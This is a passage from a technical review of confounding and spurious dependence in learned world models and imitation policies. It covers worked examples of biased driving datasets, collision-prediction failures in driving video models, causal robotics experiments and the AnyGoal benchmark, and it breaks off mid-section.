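p(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ p(s′ | h, z, a) · p(z | h),

where the sums run over the values of z. The formulas contain the same physics and differ only in how they weight the hidden circumstances. In the door example, the light was green for 87% of the presses of B but only 40% of the time overall.

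The weights are equal if the action gives no further information about z once h is known. A hidden variable therefore causes no bias if the behaviour policy does not respond to it. Yang and colleagues stress that researchers often confuse missing information with confounding. Missing information makes predictions less certain, but it biases them only if it also influenced the recorded actions.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates this with a boat in a current that doesn't show in the model's camera images. An autopilot that steers from the same images, with some random variation, meets the condition because it cannot respond to the current. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it violates the condition.

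Suppose the current carries the boat 2 metres east or 2 metres west at each step, with equal probability, and the skipper steers 1 metre against it, cancelling half. When the current runs east, she steers west and the boat ends up 1 metre east. The reverse happens when it runs west. A model trained on her trips learns that steering west moves the boat east, and it predicts every recorded step exactly. A planner using this model to move the boat west will therefore steer east. In fact, steering 1 metre west moves the boat 1 metre west on average, because the current is equally likely to add 2 metres either way. If the skipper cancelled the current completely, the boat would always go straight and steering would appear to do nothing.

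Random variation in her steering reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If she adds random shifts with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the estimated effect of steering in the best linear fit is zero. With a standard deviation of 3 metres, it is 80% of the true effect.

A longer history may solve the problem if the current changes slowly, because the model can then infer the current from the previous step by subtracting the steering from the boat's movement. But if the skipper always cancels exactly half of the current, the history completely determines her steering, and the recordings never show what other steering would do. The data then meet the condition on unrecorded influences but not the one on coverage. A longer history combined with some random variation in her steering would satisfy both.

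### Which recordings meet the conditions

Engineers can check coverage by looking for histories in which the behaviour policy always took the same action, but they can't find unrecorded influences by searching the recordings, because the relevant variable is missing. Held-out recordings don't help either, since they come from the same skipper. A direct test is to set the action independently of the skipper and record what happens.

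Knowing how the data were collected can justify the assumption instead. An agent's own experience satisfies it if the model receives everything the agent's policy used. Gasse and colleagues extend this to people playing Atari games, since it is hard to imagine players knowing anything about the game's internal state beyond what they see and hear. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add simulators that record everything and many tabletop robots, provided the log contains all the information the controller used. They think such cases are less common than recent papers on world models suggest.

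A robot with a human operator may not qualify. In an example from *Counterfactual World Models*, a person controls a machine remotely and adjusts the commands for wind that the model cannot detect, as the skipper does for the current.

Even in a simulator, a model can be wrong about what actions do if it leaves out something that the policy saw. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging earns 1 point with the teddy and −0.5 with the grizzly, and running away earns 0. The model predicts the reward from the planned actions alone, without the observation of which bear appeared. If the recorded agent hugs only teddy bears, every recorded hug earns 1 point, so the model predicts 1 point for "visit forest, then hug", when the correct average is 0.25.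 The agent could see which bear it met, but the model's design made the type of bear a hidden variable. Correcting the average still would not give the best plan, which is to look first and hug only the teddy, for an average of 0.5. Any model that predicts several steps ahead from a list of actions can have this problem.

Human driving logs often fail the condition because drivers notice more than the sensors record. In another example from Gasse and colleagues, drivers brake when they see someone waiting to cross, but the person enters the camera's narrower field of view only after stepping in front of the car. A model trained on these recordings predicts that braking makes pedestrians appear, so a planner using it to avoid collisions may never brake. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) similarly points out that drivers react to horns and screeching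 tyres, which cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) do not pick up.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, list human–robot interaction, traffic that mixes human-driven and automated cars, and medical records as other domains with this problem. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment because of unrecorded symptoms that also affect the patient's recovery. Their method corrects the predicted rewards by using recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden one. But it still predicts the next state using the average weighted by p(z | h, a), so that part of the model reflects the expert's choices.

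Videos of people are harder still to learn from, because they contain no recorded actions. Engineers often use a second model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Yu and colleagues argue that the effects of actions are then generally not identifiable, even if researchers can reset the scene and try again, because the inferred action may be wrong and the video does not contain everything the person knew. The inferred action may also include part of the outcome that the person did not cause. If a current carries a boat east, the second model may label the motion as steering east. A world model trained on that label would then attribute the current's effect to the steering.

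### Counterfactuals about one recorded episode

A planner needs a prediction of what an action would do in general, given the history. People who investigate an accident ask what would have happened in that particular episode if the driver had acted differently. That question is counterfactual in the strict sense, and answering it requires more than p(s′ | h, do(a)). The literature uses the word inconsistently, and Yu and colleagues note that some papers with "counterfactual" in their titles are about interventions.

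*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording in which a car approaches an intersection and a red car then emerges from a side street. The question is what the camera would have shown if the first car had accelerated. The red car would still have emerged, but nothing in the video before the acceleration reveals it. A model given only that earlier video and the new action can predict a realistic future without the red car. This prediction may be correct about what acceleration does in general, but it is wrong about this episode.

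The standard method has three steps. The first, abduction, uses the recorded outcome to infer the hidden circumstances, such as the red car in the side street. The second replaces the action, and the third predicts the outcome with those circumstances unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested two driving world models in CARLA, a simulator that can replay the same traffic with a different action, and found that the models' direct predictions did not match the replays. The models had not received the later part of the recording, so this result alone does not show that they were wrong about the effects of actions.

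Even perfect knowledge of the effects of every intervention can leave a counterfactual (what would have happened under a different action) undetermined. *Counterfactual World Models* gives an example with two environments and a hidden number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action a produces U in both environments. Action b produces U in the first environment and 1 − U in the second. Both actions have the same distribution of outcomes in both environments, so no experiment that tries one action at a time can distinguish the environments. But if action a has just produced 0.9, action b would have produced 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second.

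An assumption about the physics can supply the missing link. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, which makes their effects nearly additive over a short time. The prediction for another action a′ is then

recorded outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for the recorded action.

On four simulated systems, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. The recorded actions in these tests were random, so there was no confounding. The correction can fail when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, for example when a worn motor delivers only part of what the controller commands.

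The correction also fails if the model is wrong about interventions. When the skipper steered 1 metre west and ended up 1 metre east, the current must have carried her 2 metres east, which is where she would have ended up without steering. A model with the true average effect of steering gives this answer. The model trained on her own trips predicts a shift of 1 metre east for her recorded steering and no shift without steering, so the correction puts the unsteered boat at 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is on course.

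## What do the driving examples show?

Many of the standard examples of spurious dependence come from driving, but some are stronger evidence than others. Some, like the wiper story, are thought experiments, and nobody trained a model to test them. Others come from small simulations, where the researchers know the true causes, or from recordings of real traffic, where they usually don't. Several of the experiments also test imitation policies, which copy a driver, instead of world models.

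### The brake light on the dashboard

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive by copying a person's actions. The first receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. It learns to brake whenever the light is on. The second receives the same image with the dashboard hidden, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both match the driver closely on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road.

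This is also a thought experiment, and the paper gives no measurements for it. To see how the first network could look accurate, suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light in each image shows whether the brake was on one image earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on differs from the driver only in the first image of the braking and the first image after it, so it is right in 598 of 600 images, or 99.7%. But when it drives by itself, it never brakes, because the light only comes on after the car has started braking.

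In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues used the previous action in place of the light. The five simulated tasks were MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the expert's previous action to the state variables in the first two tasks and printed a symbol for it on the screen in the games. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action, replacing it with random noise in the first two tasks and using the original screen in the games.

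All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When they controlled the game or robot, the networks that received the previous action earned less reward. They needed many more demonstrations to catch up, and in some tasks they never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol was better at predicting the expert but worse at playing.

The researchers then removed the dependence by training a single network to work with any subset of its inputs. They tested it in the environment with different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, they found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost reward. Because the demonstrations stayed the same, this is strong evidence that reliance on the previous action caused most of the loss.

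The usual statistical test could not have identified the right subset from the demonstrations alone. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the previous action, a false cause, carried 0.65 bits. Once the previous state and action were known, each of the three carried less than 0.03 bits, because the past already determined all of them. A method that looks for inputs with additional information would therefore have rejected the true causes along with the false one.

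De Haan and colleagues cite a 2019 driving experiment by Dequan Wang, Coline Devin and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Policies that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than policies without them, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But they averaged more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, and needed more interventions, 2.9 against 1.3. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse. But the collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.7 with past positions and 2.6 without, and past positions also contain information that a driver needs.

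*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Atari test with human experts, training networks to copy their play in 15 games. Showing the previous action on the screen lowered the average score in every game, by 1% in Freeway, 64% in DemonAttack and about a quarter in the median game.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also recorded where the players looked, and penalised a network if its strongest activations were elsewhere in the image. This raised scores by an average of 27% when the symbol for the previous action was visible and 13% when it wasn't. Ignoring the symbol therefore probably explains part of the benefit, but not all of it. The same method improved driving in the CARLA simulator by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% in new weather and lighting. The researchers had picked ten driving tasks with a high risk of causal confusion, but they did not compare versions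 with and without a misleading input, so the CARLA result doesn't show what the network stopped relying on.

All of these networks are policies, so the experiments did not test whether world models learn to rely on the brake light. A world model trained on images that include the light could make a related mistake by predicting deceleration from the light instead of the pedal. A planner using that model would then predict that pressing the pedal has no effect until the light is on. The experiments do support the general point that accurate predictions on recordings can hide a harmful dependence.

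### Planners and the car's own speed

More recent work studies planners that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. They learn from human driving, in which the car's speed over the last few seconds predicts the driver's next move well. A planner can therefore score well by continuing what the car was already doing. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a spurious dependence, because a driver should respond to the surroundings.

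They tested it by giving two planners a false speed. One was VAD-tiny, a standard planner, and the other was their own version, CausalVAD. Both planned three seconds ahead on recordings from nuScenes, a dataset of real city driving. The error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path:

| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny error | VAD-tiny collisions | CausalVAD error | CausalVAD collisions |
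|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| Half the correct speed | 3.80 m | 0.99% | 2.84 m | 0.29% |
| 1.5 times the correct speed | 4.08 m | 1.67% | 3.26 m | 0.88% |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.02% | 4.80 m | 1.20% |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 11.62% | 6.01 m | 5.19% |

Both planners depend on the speed they receive, but that dependence is not necessarily spurious, because a car's speed partly determines where it will be. At 10 m/s, it covers 20 metres in two seconds. Even a perfect planner would plan the wrong path if its speedometer were faulty, unless it could work out the correct speed from the images. A better test would keep the speed correct and change something in the scene that should alter the plan, such as a car cutting in. Tang and colleagues show one scene of this kind, in which VAD-tiny attends to the car's own past path and fails to slow down in time, while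 CausalVAD slows down.

CausalVAD is also less robust than its absolute errors suggest. Its errors are smaller than VAD-tiny's with every false speed, but they are also smaller with the correct speed. At half the correct speed, CausalVAD's error is 5.3 times its normal size and VAD-tiny's is 5.1 times. The relative difference is large only at the impossible speed of 100 m/s, where CausalVAD's error is 11 times its normal size and VAD-tiny's is 25 times.

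The method is based on the averaging formula from the door example, which averaged a button's effect over the colours of the light. Nobody has recorded the confounders in a driving scene, so Tang and colleagues replace them with clusters of the network's own internal features, meant to represent typical driving contexts. They subtract what the context predicts from the features the planner uses. The clusters may not match the real confounders.

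Tang and colleagues also compared turns with straight driving, which makes up 75% of the nuScenes scenes. VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.75 metres on straight roads to 1.07 metres in turns, while CausalVAD's rose from 0.55 to 0.69. They attribute the difference to a learned habit of driving straight. But a shortage of turning examples would have a similar effect even in a planner that used all the right inputs. VAD-tiny's collision rate was lower in turns, at 0.29% against 0.48% on straight roads.

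In Bench2Drive, a simulated test in which the planner controls the car, CausalVAD successfully completed 19% of its routes and VAD-tiny completed 14%. This is some evidence that the change helps when the planner's actions determine what it encounters next. But DriveMoE, a planner designed for this kind of test, completed 49%, so spurious dependence cannot be the only reason VAD-tiny completed so few.

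### The toy car and the pendulum

Zhu and colleagues did test a world model, using the toy car described earlier. If the car's speed never changes and it never reverses, a model can infer its forward velocity from its sideways velocity. At a speed of 5, for example, a sideways velocity of 3 always goes with a forward velocity of 4. If a new policy drives at a speed of 10 with the same sideways velocity, the forward velocity is about 9.5. A model that relies on the sideways velocity still predicts 4, so its predicted position is off by about 5.5 units after a single step.

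The researchers trained policies on three datasets. The "random" data came from random policies, which stayed close to the starting point. The "medium" data came from one partly trained policy and were the least varied, because that policy followed a fixed path to the destination. The "replay" data came from the whole training history of that policy and were the most varied.

Their method, FOCUS, first tests which current variables help to predict each next variable when the other current variables are known. It then blocks the inputs that don't help and trains a policy in the resulting world model. They compared it with MOPO, which has a dense world model and lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. FOCUS trains its policy with the same algorithm. They also tested LNCM, a method for finding causal structure that was designed for agents that can experiment. On these fixed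 datasets, LNCM classified only 52% of the possible dependencies correctly, close to guessing, while FOCUS classified 99% correctly.

The final returns, where higher is better, were:

| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO (dense) | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car, random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 |
| Toy car, medium | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 |
| Toy car, replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 |
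| Pendulum, random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 |

FOCUS did much better than the dense model on the random and replay data for the toy car. All three methods failed on the narrowest dataset, the one with the fixed path, and FOCUS had the lowest average return. One would expect spurious correlations to be strongest in this dataset and a causal model to help most. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even a causal model can fail when the data is extremely biased.

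This failure has two possible explanations. FOCUS may have found the right inputs but had no data about the rest of the surface. Or it may have found the wrong inputs, because its statistical test cannot separate two variables if one always determines the other. The test failed for the same reason in MountainCar. The paper gives a single accuracy figure for the structures that FOCUS found, rather than one for each dataset, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

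The other task was an inverted pendulum, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. FOCUS beat the dense model by 22.4 on the narrowest data, 15.0 on the random data and 5.8 on the most varied data. The theory predicts this pattern, since varied data weaken spurious correlations, but the returns on the replay data overlap heavily. Zhu and colleagues also mixed the medium data with increasing amounts of replay data, and found that FOCUS did well with only a little of it, while the dense model needed a lot.

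These returns are the most direct evidence among the driving examples that a causal world model can lead to a better policy, but the reason is less clear. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much the dense model relied on the sideways velocity, so some of its errors may have come from irrelevant inputs. LNCM, whose structures were barely better than guesses, also had higher average returns than the dense model on the random data in both tasks. LNCM's toy car results are too noisy to prove much, but they leave open the possibility that simply blocking some inputs helps.

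The pendulum was the only task the researchers reported from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. MuJoCo runs many small simulation steps between recorded states. In most of its robots, a change in one joint spreads to nearly every other variable in that time, so almost every input is a true cause of every output. A causal model then has nothing to block and becomes the same as a dense one. The pendulum is an exception because few of its variables affect each other even after many small steps. Blocking inputs is therefore useful only when each output has few causes over the time between recorded states.

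### Collisions that driving models fail to predict

The largest test of driving world models on real footage is in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), which addresses the near-absence of collisions in the usual driving datasets. Accidents are rare, and the people who record the data usually brake or steer away in time, so the recordings almost always show dangerous situations ending safely. The paper calls this form of selective recording survivorship bias.

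The researchers tested Vista and GEM, two world models that generate video of what a car's camera would record. They used 100 real videos of accidents involving the car carrying the camera, and started the predictions at four points between 2 seconds and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one image and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. People who didn't know which model had produced each video then judged whether it showed a collision.

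Even 0.5 seconds before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. The researchers' own model did so in 86%. They trained it on ordinary nuScenes driving and accident footage, including more than 6,000 crash clips.

The generated videos avoided the collisions in four ways:

- The car with the camera left the path that the model had received, for example by slowing down or stopping.
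- The two vehicles moved at the same speed, so that the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze or degraded.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user faded out of the picture.

The first was the most common for both Vista and GEM, and the first two together made up nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car and they collide. Vista made the van disappear, and GEM made the car stop. In another, the car runs into the vehicle ahead. Vista kept the two at a constant distance, and GEM made the vehicle ahead accelerate away.

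A model could also get a high score by predicting collisions everywhere. To check for this, the researchers used 50 collision-free clips from the same accident videos and 100 from nuScenes. Their model generated a false collision in 8% of the first group, compared with 2% for Vista, and in at most 1% of the second. With only 50 clips in the first group, their model's true rate there could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Even low rates matter because accidents are rare. If one clip in 1,000 led to a collision, a model with these figures would give about 93 false alarms for each correct alarm at a false collision rate of 8%, and about 12 at 1%.

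The collision-free clips came from early in the accident videos, before anything had gone wrong, so they include few near misses. A model that predicted a crash whenever another vehicle filled much of the image could therefore do well on both tests.

The input may also have revealed the outcome, because the path that each model received continued past the moment of impact. The study's timing figures imply about six frames a second, and the models trained in the study read the path at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. For predictions starting 0.5 seconds before impact, all four positions come after the crash. A model trained on thousands of crashes could learn to associate such paths with collisions. It would then be relying on an effect of the collision, much as the driving policy relied on the brake light. The researchers smoothed the paths, which blurs a sudden stop but doesn't fully remove it.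 The 86% may therefore overstate how well the model predicts collisions from the scene itself.

### Choosing between two paths

The study's other experiments avoid this problem because they use the models to choose between paths that contain no record of a crash. In the first, two driving planners each proposed a path in 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic. The researchers selected scenes in which one path succeeded and the other failed. A world model generated a video for each path, and a scoring rule rewarded videos that showed safety, progress and comfort.

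Choosing paths with Vista's videos gave an average benchmark score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the new model and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. Because the failed paths all scored below 0.2, these averages mean that Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58–66% of the scenes and the new model in 77–82%. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers chose scenes with a clear winner, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary driving.

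In the second experiment, a person drove a van towards a crossing at low speed while others pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a cart. The researchers recorded six crossings and later asked each model to choose between driving on and braking at 60 moments. They counted the driver's own action as correct:

| Moment | Correct choice | Vista | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy starts to cross | Drive on | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
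| While the dummy is crossing | Brake | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

All three of the new model's errors were decisions to brake just before the dummy started to cross. Vista's errors were far more dangerous. In one case, it produced a video in which the dummy stayed at the same distance although the van kept moving, and driving on scored 0.75 while braking scored 0.59. With the new model, driving on scored 0.06 and braking 0.98.

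This is good evidence that the failure to predict collisions can change a decision, although 60 moments from six similar crossings are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests. The scoring rule also favours slowing down whenever the video for the current motion contains a hazard. A model can therefore pass by recognising danger ahead, even if it is bad at predicting the effect of braking. None of the models controlled the van. The new model takes 23 seconds to generate one video, which is too slow for driving.

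### The data, the loss or the architecture

Besides being trained on accident videos, the new model differs from Vista and GEM in its architecture and its modified training loss, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. Its training data also included other videos from the dashcam collection that supplied the test scenes.

The researchers trained a version without the modified loss. They tested how closely vehicles and pedestrians in the video followed paths the researchers had drawn, and the full model did better, especially with pedestrians. But they didn't report how often the version without the loss predicted the 100 collisions. They also didn't retrain Vista or GEM on accident videos, or train their own model without those videos. The accident videos are the most likely reason for the improvement, since they contain the outcome that was missing,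 but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

Two other projects trace the problem to the training data. *ReSim* (2025) argues that driving models cannot show the results of bad driving, such as collisions, because the recordings they learn from contain only good driving. It therefore adds simulated drives with random steering and speed to the training data. *SAFER* (2026) trains a world model on simulated failures, produced by partly trained drivers and by deliberate disturbances from which the car can recover. On 76 routes, a policy that copies an expert had a driving score of 0.65. Planning with the *SAFER* model and adapting it during driving raised the score to 0.77, and adding data about pedestrians raised it to 0.80.

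Accident videos add an outcome that was missing from the model's earlier training data. Random steering mainly adds examples of what happens when a driver doesn't react to danger in the usual way, though some of those drives also end in collisions.

### Spurious dependence or a missing outcome

The shortage of collisions could explain why Vista and GEM fail, even if neither model relies on a spurious correlation. A model that was never trained on video of two cars touching has no evidence of what contact looks like, even when it uses all the right inputs. That would explain poor or frozen images around the moment of impact.

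It doesn't explain why the gap between the vehicles often failed to close in the first place. To predict that two cars are about to touch, a model mostly has to continue their current motion, and ordinary recordings are full of moving cars. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) uses a world model to predict the positions of nearby vehicles for the next two seconds, and a separate program to check whether any of them would collide. Half of the model's training episodes included deliberately wrong actions, and it predicted 98% of collisions in a driving simulator. But a simple rule that keeps every other vehicle's speed and direction constant predicted 95% without any training data, let alone examples of collisions.

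The same held when the car used the predictions to drive. In simulated motorway merging, Qu and colleagues' car collided in 26.0% of runs without predictions, 2.4% with the learned model and 2.8% with the simple rule. In replayed recordings of real traffic, it collided in 48.2%, 2.8% and 1.8% of runs, respectively. The learned model had the advantage of predicting how other drivers would react, which let the car stop sooner when a passenger asked.

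The comparison with Vista is somewhat unfair, because Qu and colleagues gave their system exact positions and speeds, whereas Vista received a single image in the accident test, which doesn't show how fast another car is moving. Still, the result shows that a predictor can foresee most collisions without any examples of them.

Vista and GEM most often avoided a collision by moving the car off the path they had been given, which also suggests a problem beyond a missing outcome. In ordinary recordings, drivers nearly always brake or steer away from a close obstacle, so a model can predict the next images from the obstacle and make little use of the path. This would be the same spurious dependence as in the red-light example, with the obstacle in place of the light.

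Other explanations remain possible. The researchers estimated the accident paths from video, and Vista and GEM may follow such paths less closely in unfamiliar footage even when there is no danger. A test could give the models the same kind of path in similar scenes with and without an obstacle ahead. If the car left its path only when there was an obstacle, the obstacle would be the cause. Retraining the models on varied driving with every collision removed would then show how much of the problem remains when the training data lacks only collisions.

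## What do the robotics experiments show?

In a simulator, researchers can move one object and leave everything else unchanged, which they could not do with the accident videos. They also know which variables affect which, because they wrote the rules. Some robotics researchers have put an irrelevant object somewhere it has never been and checked whether a model's other predictions change. Others have given the robot a task that combines only familiar objects and movements, but in new ways.

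### Two doors and a clock

Wang and colleagues describe a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model of door A also takes the angle of door B and the time as inputs, although neither affects door A. If door B is at an angle that never occurred in training, or the clock shows a time absent from the training data, the model can mispredict door A, even if the robot has opened that door thousands of times.

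The clock could cause either of the two faults described earlier. If the robot worked at random hours, the time was an irrelevant input. If the robot opened door A every morning at nine, the model may have a spurious dependence on the time. The later experiments tested only the first case.

### Moving only what does not matter

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in two simulations. In the "chemical" environment, the agent picks one of ten objects and sets it to one of five colours. The change then spreads to other objects according to a causal graph. The researchers used three graphs: a chain, a "collider" in which several objects affect the same one, and a full graph in which each object affects all the later ones. The objects' positions change at random and have no effect on the colours.

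The other simulation has a robot arm at a table with three blocks. The arm can pick up the red block, the green one is fixed, and the blue one moves at random. There are also three drifting markers, which have no effect on the arm or the blocks.

The researchers trained three dense models and a causal model on the same recordings. One dense model was a single network that predicted all the variables, another had a separate network for each variable, and the third was a graph neural network, which passes information between all pairs of objects. The causal model first tested which inputs helped predict each variable and then blocked the rest.

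The researchers took 5,000 transitions, replaced only the objects' positions or only the markers' positions with unfamiliar values, and scored the models' predictions for the other variables. On unchanged states, the causal and dense models did about equally well. On the changed states, the dense models' accuracy fell by 60–90% in some of the more complex environments, while the causal model kept nearly the same score.

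Moving a marker does not affect where the arm or the red block goes next, so any change in the model's predictions in this test reflects an unnecessary dependence on the marker.

One of the causal model's three training runs with the arm supports this reading. In that run, the method mistakenly kept a dependence on a marker, and the predictions became slightly worse when the markers moved.

A model that uses few inputs can still generalise poorly if it picks the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also tested Neural Production Systems, a method that lets each variable depend on only one other variable, which it selects anew in each state. In the collider environment, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 35.7% on the changed states, while the causal model scored 97.3% on both sets of states. Wang and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar position can make the method select the wrong object as the cause.

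### How extreme the test was

The markers and positions moved at random throughout this experiment, so it did not test for spurious dependence. Such a test would need a marker that followed the arm during training and moved independently afterwards.

In the chemical environment, the standard deviation of the positions also rose from about 0.01 in training to 1,000 in the main test, a factor of 100,000. With values that large, even a tiny leftover weight, like the one in the radio example, can ruin a prediction.

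With smaller changes, the graph neural network did about as well as the causal model. It performed well at a standard deviation of 100 with the collider graph and 10 with the other two graphs, which is at least 1,000 times the training spread. A dense model can therefore be quite robust to irrelevant inputs if the environment is simple and the model has enough data.

The test with the arm was more realistic, since a real robot might well encounter a marker lying beside the table instead of on it. The graph neural network did badly on this test. In training, the markers stayed within an area of 0.7 by 1 metre. In the test, their coordinates had a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 90% of markers outside that area.

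The damage can also fade as a model predicts further ahead. At a standard deviation of 1 in the collider environment, two of the dense models became more accurate over several steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models predict familiar positions for the next step even when the current ones are unfamiliar, so each rollout gradually returns to normal. Larger changes were too disruptive for this to happen.

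### From predictions to tasks

Wang and colleagues then used the models for four tasks. In the chemical environment, the agent had to match each object's colour to a goal colour. At the table, the arm had to reach a target, lift the red block, or stack it on the green one. The researchers kept each world model fixed, trained a second network to predict the reward, and chose actions with the cross-entropy planner.

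They tested the resulting policies for 100 episodes each in familiar and unseen states. The policies that used the causal model generalised best to the unseen states. These policies also needed the least training to learn lifting and stacking, though this advantage was smaller for the simpler tasks of matching and reaching.

This is evidence that the whole method makes policies more robust, but it doesn't show that the world model's predictions were responsible. The causal method also removed variables such as the markers from the reward predictor's inputs, because the robot cannot change them and they don't affect anything it can change. With the dense models, the reward predictor still received every variable, so a marker in a strange place could distort the predicted reward even if the model predicted every movement correctly. Using the same reduced reward predictor with all the models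 would separate the two effects.

### Two later versions of the test

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, made the test harder by adding 40 distractor variables, which had no effect on the robot or the objects, to two simulated robot environments. Twenty took random values between −1 and 1, and the other twenty were random mixtures of the numbers in the robot's action.

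In the test, the researchers gave the distractors a standard deviation of 10 and had the models predict 20 steps ahead. This time the 2022 causal model's errors rose considerably, because it had kept several false dependencies. A new version with fewer false dependencies had errors about as large in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. A method for learning causal models can therefore still leave some spurious correlations in the model.

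The action mixtures make this test a little more like the wiper example, because they contain information about what the robot just did. If the robot tends to continue its movements, that information can help predict what happens next. A model could therefore have learned a spurious dependence on the mixtures, much as the driving policies relied on the previous action. But the test changed both kinds of distractor at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

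The researchers also tested policies for picking up and stacking blocks, with every variable irrelevant to the task set to random noise. Success rates held up for policies that received only the relevant variables, whether the new method or the researchers had chosen them. Policies that used the 2022 method's selection did worse. That method keeps everything the robot can move, including two blocks that the stacking task doesn't need.

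In this experiment, the world model only helped choose the policy's inputs, and the policy then learned directly from the simulator. The failures therefore show that a policy can depend on irrelevant inputs, but they are not examples of a planner misled by bad predictions.

Cao, Feng and colleagues, a different research group, repeated the 2022 prediction test in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025). They trained causal models on data from an agent that sought out situations where its actions had a large and predictable influence (called "empowerment"). These models were about as accurate on 5,000 transitions with unfamiliar positions as on those with familiar ones. They did better than both the dense models and the 2022 causal model.

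This makes it unlikely that the original result was peculiar to one group's training. But Cao and colleagues used the same simulations, with the same randomly moving objects, so their result is also mainly about irrelevant inputs.

The experiments also included tasks with camera images, including one in which a robot had to turn a screen green while a video played in the background. In the tasks with distractions, the experiments compared the causal agent with another causal method. They compared it with DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent without an explicit causal graph, only in tasks without distractions. The image results therefore don't show how much a moving background harms an ordinary world model.

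### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam and colleagues released a different kind of test in October 2026. Their benchmark, AnyGoal, changes the robot's goal, which also changes the combinations of states and actions. Every object is still where it might have been in training, and the robot makes only familiar movements.

The main example starts from Push-T, a standard task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. The expert recordings show the agent in many places, moving in many directions. But when the agent is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards the block. As in the red-light example, a model could predict much of this movement without using the action.

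In a variant called Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. This only requires moving across open space, which the agent does routinely in Push-T. Even so, the success rate of LeWorldModel, a model trained on Push-T, fell from 85% to 27%.

To state the idea exactly, let Z₁, …, Z_K be the sets of values that each part of the state takes in training, and let A be the set of recorded actions. The combinations that someone could build from these familiar parts are

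C× = Z₁ × … × Z_K × A.

The recordings usually cover only a small part of C×. With two state variables and one action, each with ten possible values, C× contains 1,000 combinations, but ten recordings are enough to show every value once. AnyGoal tests the models on combinations in C× that are rare or absent in the recordings. A model that ignores its action cannot pass this test, because it makes the same prediction for two actions that have different effects.

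The benchmark has four base tasks and eight variants:

| Base task | Variant in free space | Variants with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target in another room | TR-Route: follow a bent route | None |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into position | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the goal shape to form a plus; Antigoal: push the block away from the goal |
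| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and move it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

### Checking that the parts are familiar

Nam and colleagues compared each variant with its base task, one variable or small group of variables at a time. In Push-T, for instance, they checked the agent's position, the block's position, the block's angle and the action. Each had to pass three tests:

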